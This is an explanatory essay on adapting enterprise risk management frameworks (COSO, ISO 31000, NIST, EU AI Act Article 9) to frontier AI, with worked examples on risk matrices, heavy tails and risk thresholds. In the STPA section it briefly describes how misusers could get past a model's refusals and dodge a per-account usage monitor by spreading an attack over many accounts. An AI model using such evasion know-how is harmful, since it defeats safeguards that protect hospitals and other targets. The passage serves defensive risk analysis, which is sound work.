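# Enterprise risk management as a template for managing AI risk

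## Enterprise risk management and its adaptation to AI

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is the practice of managing all of an organisation's risks together, under its leadership and in relation to its objectives. Before ERM, each department usually managed the risks closest to its own work. The treasury hedged against currency movements, another department bought fire insurance, the safety office dealt with accidents, and no one assessed the combined risk. Under ERM, the board considers these risks together and decides how much risk the organisation should take and for which objectives.

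Most enterprise risk management (ERM) draws on two documents. One is the ERM framework of COSO, a committee of American accounting and auditing bodies, and the other is ISO 31000, a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization. Standards bodies have since adapted them for organisations that use or build AI, and the European Union has written a related process into law. Some researchers want to apply the same approach to frontier AI companies, which develop general-purpose models that are among the most capable.

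### From accounting fraud to enterprise risk

In 1985, after a run of corporate failures and fraud cases in the United States, five professional associations sponsored the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting. It became known as the Treadway Commission after its chairman, James Treadway, a former commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 1987 the commission recommended, among other things, that its sponsors develop common guidance on internal control, the checks a company uses to assure itself that its accounts are reliable, its operations work and its staff obey the law. The sponsors' committee, called the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), published that guidance in 1992 and revised it in 2013.

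Someone who reviews internal controls takes the company's objectives as given and checks whether the company meets them reliably. COSO's first ERM framework, published in 2004, also covered how a company sets its objectives, which events might disrupt them and how it should respond. The 2017 revision tied risk more closely to strategy. Under it, a board should consider risk while choosing a strategy, not only while managers carry it out.

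*Realize the Full Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Calagna, Cassidy and Park, 2021) lists the five components of the 2017 framework: governance and culture; strategy and objective-setting; performance; review and revision; and information, communication and reporting. Most of the twenty principles under these components are what one would expect (the first is that the board oversees risk), but two need some explanation. Principle 7 is that the organisation defines its risk appetite, the kinds and amount of risk it is willing to accept in pursuit of its objectives. If this isn't done centrally, project managers each decide for themselves. Principle 14 is that the organisation develops a "portfolio view" of risk. Suppose ten product teams each build on the same AI model, and each accepts a small chance that the model leaks customer data. Every team may be within its own limit, but a single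 flaw in the model would affect all ten at once, and only someone looking across the whole company can notice this shared risk.

### The ISO 31000 process, applied to one decision

ISO published ISO 31000 in 2009 and revised it in 2018. It is guidance, so companies can follow it but cannot be certified to it. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. AI adaptations borrow most heavily from the standard's risk management process, whose stages *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes for AI readers. To illustrate the process, suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and must decide whether to release it.

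The company starts by setting the scope, context and criteria of the assessment. For the scope, it decides whether to assess the bare model or the model connected to tools that let it run code and browse the internet, and whether to include use by its own staff. The external context includes who would want to use such a model for attacks, how fast defenders usually fix known flaws, and what the law requires. The criteria are the measures of risk the company will use and the level of risk it will accept. It should write these down before it sees any test results, because a company that sets the acceptable level afterwards, with a launch date approaching, will be tempted to set it just above the model's measured risk.

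The next step is risk identification, which means finding and describing the sources of risk, the events that could follow, and their causes and consequences. Here one source is the model's ability to write working attack code. One event is that a criminal group uses it to break into a hospital's network, and the consequence is that the hospital turns patients away. Other events are less obvious, such as the theft of the model or an attack by a customer who passed every check. The company enters all of this in a risk register. Ziosi and colleagues add that a register should record the assumptions and methods behind each entry, so that an auditor can trace it later.

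In risk analysis, the company estimates how likely each event is and how severe its consequences would be, given the safeguards already in place. It might test the model on hacking exercises, compare novices who have the model with novices who do not, and ask security specialists how many groups have both the motive and the means to misuse it. The result may be a probability, a range, or a cell in a risk matrix, which is a grid of likelihood and impact categories.

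In risk evaluation, the company compares that result with the criteria. It can then decide to go ahead, consider further safeguards, gather better evidence, or reconsider the objective itself, since it may not need to sell this ability to the general public.

If the risk is too high, the company moves to risk treatment, for which ISO lists several options. The company can avoid the risk by not releasing the model. It can make misuse less likely by vetting customers and training the model to refuse certain requests, or reduce the consequences, for instance by giving software maintainers access some months before anyone else. It can share the risk through contracts or insurance, or knowingly retain it. Treatments bring risks of their own. For example, a thief who obtains a list of vetted customers learns whose accounts to steal. The company must therefore assess the residual risk, which is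 the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, and treat it again if it is still too high.

Some activities run alongside all of these stages. The company consults people outside the project, who here would include the maintainers of widely used software and probably a government security agency. It monitors what happens after release and reviews its conclusions when something changes, such as when someone finds a new way around the model's refusals. It also records and reports what it decided and why.

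ISO's sequence of risk management tasks can be applied to AI with little difficulty. But ISO gives no figure for acceptable risk, and very little in the sequence determines whose losses the company should count. Managers could complete every stage conscientiously while counting only lawsuits, lost customers and damage to the company's reputation.

### What the AI versions add

The most direct adaptation is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), usually cited as ISO/IEC 23894. (The IEC is ISO's counterpart for electrical and electronic technology.) The standard's clauses match those of ISO 31000 one for one, with AI-specific guidance added where the drafters thought it necessary. For three of ISO 31000's eight principles, the entry reads only "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018."

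The additions are sensible but general. Organisations should expect historical information about AI to be limited and expectations to change quickly. Developers should track further uses of their systems, though contracts and intellectual property rights may limit what they can see. Some systems keep learning after release, which makes a one-off assessment unreliable. Annexes list common objectives and sources of risk, and map the process onto the life cycle of an AI system. The company with the hacking model would get a better checklist for the first two stages and a strong suggestion to keep checking for risks after release.

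Calagna and colleagues, of the accounting firm Deloitte, wrote their guidance for COSO with a different reader in mind, the executive of an ordinary company that is adopting AI. They give practical advice on each of the five components, such as keeping an inventory of AI systems and showing the board all AI projects together. In the Deloitte survey they cite, only about 26% of companies using AI had a single executive responsible for its risks, and about 34% kept a formal inventory of their systems. They list five responses to risk: accept, avoid, reduce, share and "pursue", which means taking on more risk for better performance. In the same survey, 56% of adopters were slowing down because of emerging risks. Calagna and colleagues doubt that companies can keep slowing down and remain competitive, and suggest managing the risks better "rather than tapping the brakes".

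COSO returned to AI in February 2026 with a publication on generative AI, this time building on its internal control framework rather than its ERM framework. According to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, the guidance starts from what the technology does in a business, such as extracting data or processing transactions, and ties the risks to the 17 principles of the 2013 framework. It includes a six-step roadmap (govern, inventory, assess, design, implement, monitor) and covers "shadow AI", the tools that staff use without approval. Language models give variable answers where older software gave fixed ones, so auditors need some way to rely on accounts that a model helped prepare. The return to internal control therefore makes sense for COSO's core audience, but the guidance has little bearing on whether to release a dangerous model.

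The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, dividing the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and culture, and applies across the other three. "Map" corresponds roughly to setting the context and identifying risks in ISO's process, "measure" to analyzing them, and "manage" to prioritizing and treating them.

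NIST took its definition of risk management from ISO 31000 and its definition of residual risk from ISO Guide 73, ISO's risk vocabulary. It adapted its definition of risk from ISO 31000 and its definition of risk tolerance (an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives) from Guide 73. Importantly, NIST's definition of risk combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences and no longer mentions the organisation's objectives. NIST also wants users to map impacts on individuals, communities and society as a whole, as Ziosi and colleagues note. Its framework is the first of these documents to give noticeable weight to people outside the organisation, although it is voluntary and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is too much.

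### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes risk management a legal duty for some AI systems. Article 9 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product. The provider, roughly the company that develops such a system and sells it under its own name, must run a risk management system throughout the product's life. It must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and estimate and evaluate them for the intended use and for foreseeable misuse. It must also take account of what it learns after sale and adopt suitable measures so that the residual risk, for each hazard and for the system overall, is "judged to be acceptable".

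The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, points out that the results also help determine what other duties under the Act require. For instance, a provider has to ensure "effective" human oversight and "appropriate" data, and how much oversight is effective depends on the risks.

*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022) gives the closest early reading of Article 9, based on the draft then before lawmakers. Schuett reads the article as a backstop to the Act's specific requirements on data, documentation, oversight and accuracy. Some risk will remain after a provider has met them all, and Article 9 requires the provider to find that risk and reduce it to an acceptable level. By Schuett's definitions, a provider has "established" a risk management system when the responsible decision-makers have approved its policies and procedures, and has "implemented" it only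 when the employees concerned understand what is expected of them and act accordingly. "Documented" means that the provider can show the system to an authority on request, and "maintained" means that the provider reviews it regularly.

Schuett had to supply these definitions because the draft had none. The draft also didn't define "risk management system" or prescribe a method for identifying risks, so providers would have to use existing techniques such as incident databases and scenario analysis. Its use of "risk analysis" was confusing because it listed risk estimation as a separate step, though the term normally includes it. Schuett filled many of the gaps from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards, because the process in the draft seemed to derive from it. It remained unclear whether Article 9 protects individuals directly, which would make it easier for them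 to sue in some member states.

The largest gap in the article is that it does not specify who decides whether a risk is "acceptable", or by what standard. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) treats this vagueness as the central problem of the draft, and finds that both chambers of the EU's legislature had noticed it. The Council wanted to limit the duty to the risks "most likely to occur", which the paper considers perhaps too narrow. That seems right, since catastrophes are seldom the most likely outcome. Parliament preferred language about proportionality, including a requirement that measures be "appropriate and targeted", a phrase that survives in the final law. The phrase protects providers from having to address every conceivable risk and gives an authority grounds to object when precautions are plainly out of proportion to the danger, but it does not set how large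 a risk may remain.

The obligations for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers cited delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

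The standards matter because a provider that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement once the EU has published the standard's reference. The two responsible bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that Parliament's staff keep up to date, reports that only a standard on quality management had appeared by October 2026. The standard for Article 9, prEN 18228, is a draft. CEN and CENELEC's committee finished a version in December 2025, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). National standards bodies then collected comments on it, until 9 July 2026 in Finland (SFS, 2026) and until 11 November in Germany (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

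Even the finished standard is unlikely to fill the gap that Article 9 leaves. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". In practice, the company that wants to sell the product will therefore be the first to judge whether its risks are acceptable.

Article 9 also does not apply to the company with the hacking model, unless somebody builds the model into a high-risk system. General-purpose models have their own chapter of the Act and a separate Code of Practice. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for them.

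### Risk to the company and risk to everyone else

The European draft states that it "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", which is the purpose of ERM. CEN and CENELEC define risk by the probability and severity of harm, meaning harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, had pressed for this. It argued that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations that use AI, and that managing risks to those objectives differs fundamentally from addressing risks to individuals. ISO/IEC warn in a note to their own AI guidance that the two meanings of "risk" often cause confusion.

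The difference would be small if companies bore the full consequences of the harm they cause others, but they bear only some of them. Calagna and colleagues mention that failures of data governance can harm people, and they list societal stresses among the risks of AI, but the consequences they name are reputational damage, lost shareholder value, fines and lawsuits. These may be a decent proxy for ordinary harms, since a company that injures its customers usually suffers such consequences.

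A company's losses are a poor proxy for public harm once the harm exceeds the most the company can lose, which is about what it is worth. A company that considers only its own position ignores any harm beyond that point, though the public still bears it. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that costs $1 trillion, and its developer is worth $50 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion for society but at most $50 million for the company, even if courts would hold it liable for everything. A $200 million safeguard that removes the danger would therefore be well worth its cost to the public but not to the shareholders. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Some ERM techniques have this problem built into them. For example, risk bearing capacity, which Ziosi and colleagues describe, sets the limit by how much risk an organisation can take without endangering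 its own stability or long-term goals.

Neither COSO nor ISO 31000 dictates what a company's objectives are, so a frontier AI company can make "cause no catastrophe" one of them and direct its whole risk management process toward it. This is probably the best way to use ERM as a template. But the protection depends on how firmly the company holds to that objective when it competes with revenue, and ISO's definition of risk, which includes favourable effects, encourages managers to weigh the two against each other.

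Ziosi and colleagues keep the order of stages from ISO 31000 so that work on frontier AI lines up with established practice, but they don't use its definition of risk. They draw the content where they can from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, because they place frontier AI among the technologies where protecting human life comes first. They therefore replace ISO's term "risk treatment" with "risk mitigation", to exclude options that leave the harm unchanged. If the company in the example buys insurance against claims from hacked hospitals, it has treated its risk in ISO's sense without making the hospitals any safer.

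Changing the definition does not fix a further limitation of the available AI standards. Ziosi and colleagues find that these standards, including ISO/IEC 23894, mainly address narrow systems and were largely written before general-purpose models arrived. This causes trouble at the first stage, when an assessor sets the scope by stating what the system is for. That is easy for a tool that reads X-rays, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, many of which its developer will never hear about, and its abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they attach. The standards also assign duties by role, such as developer, provider or user, but a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model and sells the result is arguably all of these. Ziosi and colleagues add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways others might misuse their systems.

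Ziosi and colleagues sort open problems into three types: a lack of scientific consensus, a misfit with established risk management, and a failure to implement what is already agreed. Of the ten problems they list for the planning stage, where a company sets its scope, objectives and criteria, five are misfits and five are failures to implement.

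## How risks are estimated, and what multiplying likelihood by impact gets wrong

ISO 31000 doesn't specify how a company should estimate likelihood and severity. A companion standard, IEC 31010:2019, lists techniques for doing so. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) started from that list and looked for techniques that could help frontier AI companies assess catastrophic risks.

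They added popular techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, bringing the total to more than 100. Then they dropped any technique that covers only losses to the business, neglects improbable but very severe events, checks whether people perform routine tasks reliably, or deals mainly with hardware failure. Of the rest, they favoured those that can handle interactions between events, combine the views of different kinds of people, and clarify future developments. They also preferred qualitative techniques because the probability of an AI catastrophe is so hard to estimate, though they think companies should at least attempt quantitative estimates.

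Ten techniques remained. Three help to identify risks: scenario analysis (imagining several futures and asking what could go wrong in each), the fishbone method (starting from a bad outcome and repeatedly asking how it might happen), and typologies and taxonomies (sorting known risks into categories, which exposes gaps). Five help to analyse risks: causal mapping, in which a group draws the links between events; cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how each event would change the probability of the others; bow tie analysis; the Delphi technique; and system-theoretic process analysis. Two help to evaluate risks: checklists and risk matrices. Koessler and Schuett admit that risk professionals will find all of this obvious, and don't think the ten techniques are enough for AI without direct tests of what a model can do.

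### Three techniques applied to one model

Take again the company that must decide whether to release its hacking model.

In a bow tie analysis, the company writes one undesired event in the middle of a page, such as "a criminal group gets the model's help with an attack". The causes go on the left. A criminal might steal a vetted customer's account, find a way past the model's refusals, or steal the model itself. Between each cause and the event, the company writes the controls that should block that path, such as stricter login checks. The consequences, such as a hospital losing access to its records, go on the right with the controls that would limit the damage, such as automatic alerts about unusual use. A fuller version also lists what could weaken each control, such as nobody reading the alerts at weekends.

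The diagram is quick to draw and makes missing controls easy to spot. However, it draws every path as a separate line, so it does not show when controls share a weakness. If one administrator's password opens both the login system and the alert system, a single theft defeats controls on both sides of the diagram. Koessler and Schuett also warn that some finished diagrams would be useful to an attacker and need protection.

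A basic bow tie contains no probabilities, but the company could estimate them with the Delphi technique, a structured way of collecting expert judgment. It might ask 20 cybercrime specialists how likely it is that, within a year of the model's release, criminals will use it in an attack that costs at least $100 million. Each specialist answers alone and gives reasons. The company circulates the answers and reasons without names, and the specialists revise their estimates. This repeats until they agree or their estimates stop changing, typically after two to four rounds.

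For near-term forecasts, this method usually beats both the average of individual guesses and an unstructured group discussion. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of its long-term accuracy. In that study, a panel considered 18 scenarios for the American mental health profession over 30 years and correctly predicted whether 14 of them would occur. Experts can also agree and all be wrong, especially about events that have never happened.

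System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) can find ways an accident could happen even when every part works as designed. The company lists the losses it wants to prevent (such as an attack on a hospital), the hazardous states that could lead to them (the model is giving attack code to someone the company has not vetted), and the constraints that should prevent those states. It then maps who or what can act on the system, by what means and with what information (the control structure). In this example, an automated monitor scans usage logs and raises alerts, and a small team reads the alerts and suspends accounts. For each action, the analyst asks whether it could be unsafe because it doesn't happen, happens in the wrong circumstances, happens at the wrong time, or lasts too long or stops too soon.

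A team can fail to suspend an account even when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, an attacker might spread the work over 40 accounts so that none of them looks unusual. The monitor checks accounts one at a time and raises no alert, so the team assumes that nobody is misusing the model, and the attack goes ahead. A bow tie could easily miss this because it would show monitoring and account suspension as two working controls. The inventors of STPA say that it finds more causes of accidents than other techniques do, but this is still disputed, and it may just find different ones. STPA is also slow to learn and apply, so Koessler and Schuett suggest starting with a bow tie and keeping STPA for the complicated parts.

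### How a risk matrix can rank risks backwards

Once a company has estimates, it usually compares risks using a risk matrix. In a common version, the company scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. Suppose a likelihood score of 5 means a chance of more than 50% a year, and a score of 1 means 1% or less. Suppose also that an impact score of 2 means a loss of $1 million to $10 million, and a score of 5 means a loss of more than $1 billion.

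| Risk | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Matrix score | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | $1 million | 5 × 2 = 10 | $0.9 million |
| B | 0.01 | $10 billion | 1 × 5 = 5 | $100 million |
| B with a larger loss | 0.01 | $1 trillion | 1 × 5 = 5 | $10 billion |

Risk A scores twice as high as risk B, although B's expected loss (probability times cost) is more than 100 times A's. B's score would stay the same even if it cost $1 trillion, because the top impact category has no upper limit.

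The scores only rank categories, so there is no good reason to multiply them. Adding them would make more sense, because each step on this impact scale represents roughly a tenfold increase. The scores therefore behave like logarithms, and adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the underlying quantities. But A would still score higher than B, 7 to 6, because it is four steps ahead in likelihood and only three behind in impact, even though those four steps cover a 90-fold difference and the three cover a 10,000-fold one. NVIDIA reportedly uses a formula with a third factor, likelihood × severity × observability. It is useful to know how easily someone would notice a harm, but adding a third score does not fix the problems with the other two.

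In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox showed mathematically that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. Because the categories need interpretation, two people may also give the same risk opposite ratings.

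Cox's most damaging result is that a risk matrix can do worse than chance when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that more frequent risks tend to be milder. This can happen even with a two-by-two matrix. Suppose likelihood and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, anything below 0.5 counts as low, and the two scores for every risk add up to 0.8. A risk with 0.4 on both scales is rated low and has an expected loss of 0.16. A risk with a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.1 is rated medium, but its expected loss is only 0.07. Every low-rated risk in this set has a larger expected loss than every medium-rated one, so ranking them by coin toss would be more accurate than using the matrix.

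The blog Eight to Late (2009) notes that likelihood and impact are often negatively correlated, because many situations combine frequent small problems with rare large ones. A frontier AI company surely faces both, since its models give wrong answers every hour and could, in rare cases, contribute to an engineered pandemic.

### When expected loss is a poor guide

Cox's results are a reason not to use the matrix to rank risks by size. The company can still calculate expected losses directly, as in the last column of the table. But for catastrophic risks, there are reasons to distrust even a correctly calculated expected loss.

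One problem is that nobody knows the probability. The 0.01 in the example is an assumption. An insurer can count car accidents, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that there are no relevant historical data for loss of control over an AI system. They also warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

Companies can ask experts for likelihood estimates, which are high for AI. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), experts in one study gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, twice the figure for B, and there is no track record to check the estimates against. An event counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts",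 so the category is as open-ended as the top of the impact scale above.

Expected loss is also less useful for irreversible losses, because it works best as an average over many repetitions. A company that loses $1 million in most years can treat the average as a running cost and learn from each loss. But if a permanent catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of avoiding it for 69 years is only about even, and good years afterwards cannot make up for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that other dangerous industries gradually became safer by learning from accidents, which irreversible harm would prevent.

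An expected-value calculation does seem able to account for permanence, if the company counts everything that would otherwise have followed as part of the loss. But the result then depends mostly on how much someone values the human future, and much less on anything the company can measure.

The average can also break down because of the size of the largest losses. Some kinds of damage have heavy tails, which means that extreme losses are rare but much less rare than a bell curve would imply. A common model is the Pareto distribution. For a loss X with a minimum of m, the probability that the loss exceeds some larger amount x is

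P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

where a smaller a means a heavier tail. If a is 2, losses above $10 billion are 100 times as rare as losses above $1 billion. If a is 1, they are only ten times as rare. In that case losses between $1 million and $10 million add as much to the average as losses between $10 million and $100 million, and so does every further tenfold step. The sum grows without limit, so the mean is infinite, as it is for any a of 1 or less.

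Real losses have an upper limit, so the mean exists, but rare events account for most of it. If a = 0.5, which is a very heavy tail, and losses range from a minimum of $1 million to a ceiling of $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, the average loss is about $20 billion. About 95% of that average comes from the one loss in 1,000 that exceeds $1 trillion. An analyst with records of 200 losses would have about an 82% chance of having seen none that large. The analyst also has to choose the ceiling, and quadrupling it doubles the average. No one knows what value of a would suit AI catastrophes.

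### Keeping the matrix, or drawing a curve

Koessler and Schuett nevertheless "strongly recommend" risk matrices. A matrix is easy to use and to show to a board, and it shows catastrophic risks alongside financial and reputational ones. Koessler and Schuett are aware of several flaws, including that the more finely a company describes its risks, the lower each one scores. A company could therefore make a large danger look small by listing it as several separate risks.

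They propose adding a "global" category above "catastrophic" and giving severity more weight than likelihood. In the example, a "global" category that starts at $100 billion would separate the two versions of B, and enough weight on severity would put both above A. They also propose rating the sources of a catastrophe, such as a particular dangerous ability, because these are easier to judge than the catastrophe itself.

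Where likelihood is too uncertain to score, Koessler and Schuett suggest replacing it with vulnerability. The company would then estimate how far a gang would get if it tried to misuse the hacking model, rather than how many gangs will try. It would judge this mainly by whether controls exist and work, which bow ties and STPA help to establish, and also by factors such as how fast the harm would unfold. This suits rare threats for which there are no data. But the company loses its way of telling unlikely dangers from likely ones, and a scale of "high", "medium" and "low" is no finer for vulnerability than it was for likelihood.

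Better design helps people read a matrix. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes a version with cells that grow as the risk increases, which the British government used in its 2020 National Risk Register. In the centre's study, it helped members of the public compare risks, though they still got 7 of 18 questions wrong. A matrix is probably good enough for sorting a long list of ordinary risks, as long as no decision about a catastrophic risk depends on its score. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is more permissive. Ziosi and colleagues note that it accepts a matrix entry such as "unlikely" × "high", a single word such as "moderate", or a full probability distribution.

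Deaths can instead be plotted on a frequency-number (F-N) diagram, which has no top category. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, and the height of the curve shows how often events kill at least that many people. Both axes usually rise in multiples of ten, so an event with a million deaths appears far to the right of one with a thousand. A Pareto tail appears as a straight line with a slope of −a, which lets an analyst see whether large events become rare fast enough for the average to be useful. Koessler and Schuett left these diagrams out of their ten because they regard them as a special case of the matrix that covers only fatalities. That seems to undersell them, since the curve keeps information about extreme events that a matrix discards. The harder problem for AI is estimating the frequencies.

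### Building an estimate from smaller parts

Nuclear engineers also had few disasters to count. In the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, they broke a rare catastrophe into smaller failures whose probabilities they could estimate. A fault tree works backwards from a damaged reactor core to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree works forwards from an initial fault, such as a burst pipe, through the success or failure of each safety system. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the backup cooling independently fails one time in 100, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000 a year.

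This approach, probabilistic risk assessment, assumes that people can list in advance the ways a system might fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, consider this a poor fit for AI models, which have opaque inner workings and operate in open-ended settings. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, keep the structure but ask for less exact numbers. Their assessors work through a taxonomy of AI capabilities, knowledge, means of action and areas of impact, so that they look beyond the best-known dangers. They trace paths from these features to harms and back, and record their assumptions. They then place likelihood and severity in broad bands, for example an order of magnitude wide. The bands are still categories, but each has a defined numerical meaning, which should prevent the worst ranking errors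 of an ordinary matrix.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a team from the non-profit SaferAI modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model calculates yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The team estimated these factors for attackers without AI, and again for attackers whose AI can solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty. The task scores serve as key risk indicators, or measurable stand-ins for the level of risk. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges for each factor to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

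Nine security experts supplied the estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, in a two-round Delphi study. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model that played five different experts. With the best AI of October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing, and fell in espionage by the most capable states and in ransomware against large firms. The fall is partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average. With a hypothetical AI that could solve all the chosen tasks, expected damage was significantly higher than with the 2025 systems.

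These estimates are very uncertain. In the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The mean of the human experts' distribution was above its 75th percentile, a sign of a heavy tail, and the tail became heavier as the assumed AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

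Most such models also treat their factors as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Checking this is laborious, since a model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be correlated, but correlation can change the result a great deal. If two factors are each equally likely to be 1 or 9, their product averages 25 when they are independent and 41 when they always rise and fall together. More profitable attacks probably attract more attackers, so a model that assumes independence may well underestimate the risk.

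A simpler method is to ask experts about the outcome itself. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a small group of experts estimated how the risk would change if AI that enables these self-spreading attacks became widely available. Their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Experts asked this way can allow for defenders responding as attacks mount. But a company can't work out from a single total where to put its safeguards. SaferAI's models offer a tentative guide. In them, AI helped attackers most with breaking in, running malicious code and doing the final damage, though this varied a lot between scenarios.

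## Setting a limit on acceptable risk

A company that has estimated a risk still needs a limit to compare it with. COSO's framework offers two concepts for setting one, risk appetite and tolerance. Risk appetite is broad. For example, a board might decide to take large risks with new products and very small ones with customers' data. Tolerance is narrower, and in COSO's 2017 framework it means how far performance may stray from a particular objective. A company that aims to keep its service running 99.9% of the time might tolerate 99.5% in a bad month.

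Both ideas start from what the organisation wants. That is reasonable when its owners bear the losses, because shareholders who lose money on a failed product chose to invest and would have shared the profit. But if criminals use the company's AI model to hack a hospital, the patients did not choose to invest and would not have shared the profit. A board with a large appetite for commercial risk can still owe the public a strict limit, and it cannot work out that limit from its appetite.

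A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. (NIST and SaferAI call this "risk tolerance", but COSO uses that term in a different sense.) Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that the estimate a company compares with the threshold usually counts only harm. Whoever set the threshold has already weighed the benefits.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

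In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. A single plane would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to reach that total.

The UK nuclear industry uses two bounds on risk. If a plant exposes a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, the risk is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Below 1 in 1,000,000, it is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator must usually reduce the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth, a standard called "as low as reasonably practicable".

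Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the yearly probability they accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Most regulators seem to have copied a figure from somewhere else, and few have weighed costs and benefits systematically.

A frontier AI company would have trouble copying any of these figures. Aviation measures risk per flight hour and nuclear power measures it per year, but someone who uses a model to develop a biological weapon may need several years, so a one-year limit could miss the attack. US nuclear regulators count the people within 50 miles of a plant, whereas a cyberattack can hit any country. Benefits are also harder to compare. Shipping regulators estimated the industry's benefits from company revenue, but Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue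 might barely reflect a fundamental scientific advance.

The company must also decide how many kinds of accident one limit covers. US rocket launches once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced these with one combined limit of 1 in 10,000, about the same total. If an AI company instead allows a 1% yearly chance of each of four independent catastrophes, it accepts almost a 4% chance each year that at least one happens. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI companies tend to judge risks one at a time and leave the total implicit.

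### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Companies and lawmakers mostly set limits on things that are easier to measure than risk. Compute thresholds, for example, are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act singles out general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Anyone can calculate this amount before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer scrutiny.

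A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which further safety measures become necessary, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. Companies can test whether a model has reached that level, but the danger also depends on how many people want such a weapon and how well society can defend itself. A risk threshold accounts for all of these factors, but it requires a risk estimate that nobody can yet make reliably.

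A company can use a risk threshold directly, by estimating the risk of a particular release and checking whether it exceeds the threshold. It can also use the risk threshold indirectly, to set capability thresholds. To do this, it works out in advance which abilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back under, then tests each release only for those abilities. When Koessler and colleagues wrote, companies were setting capability thresholds mostly by asking whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe, not how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, for example if hardly anyone who wants to misuse the model can get access to it.

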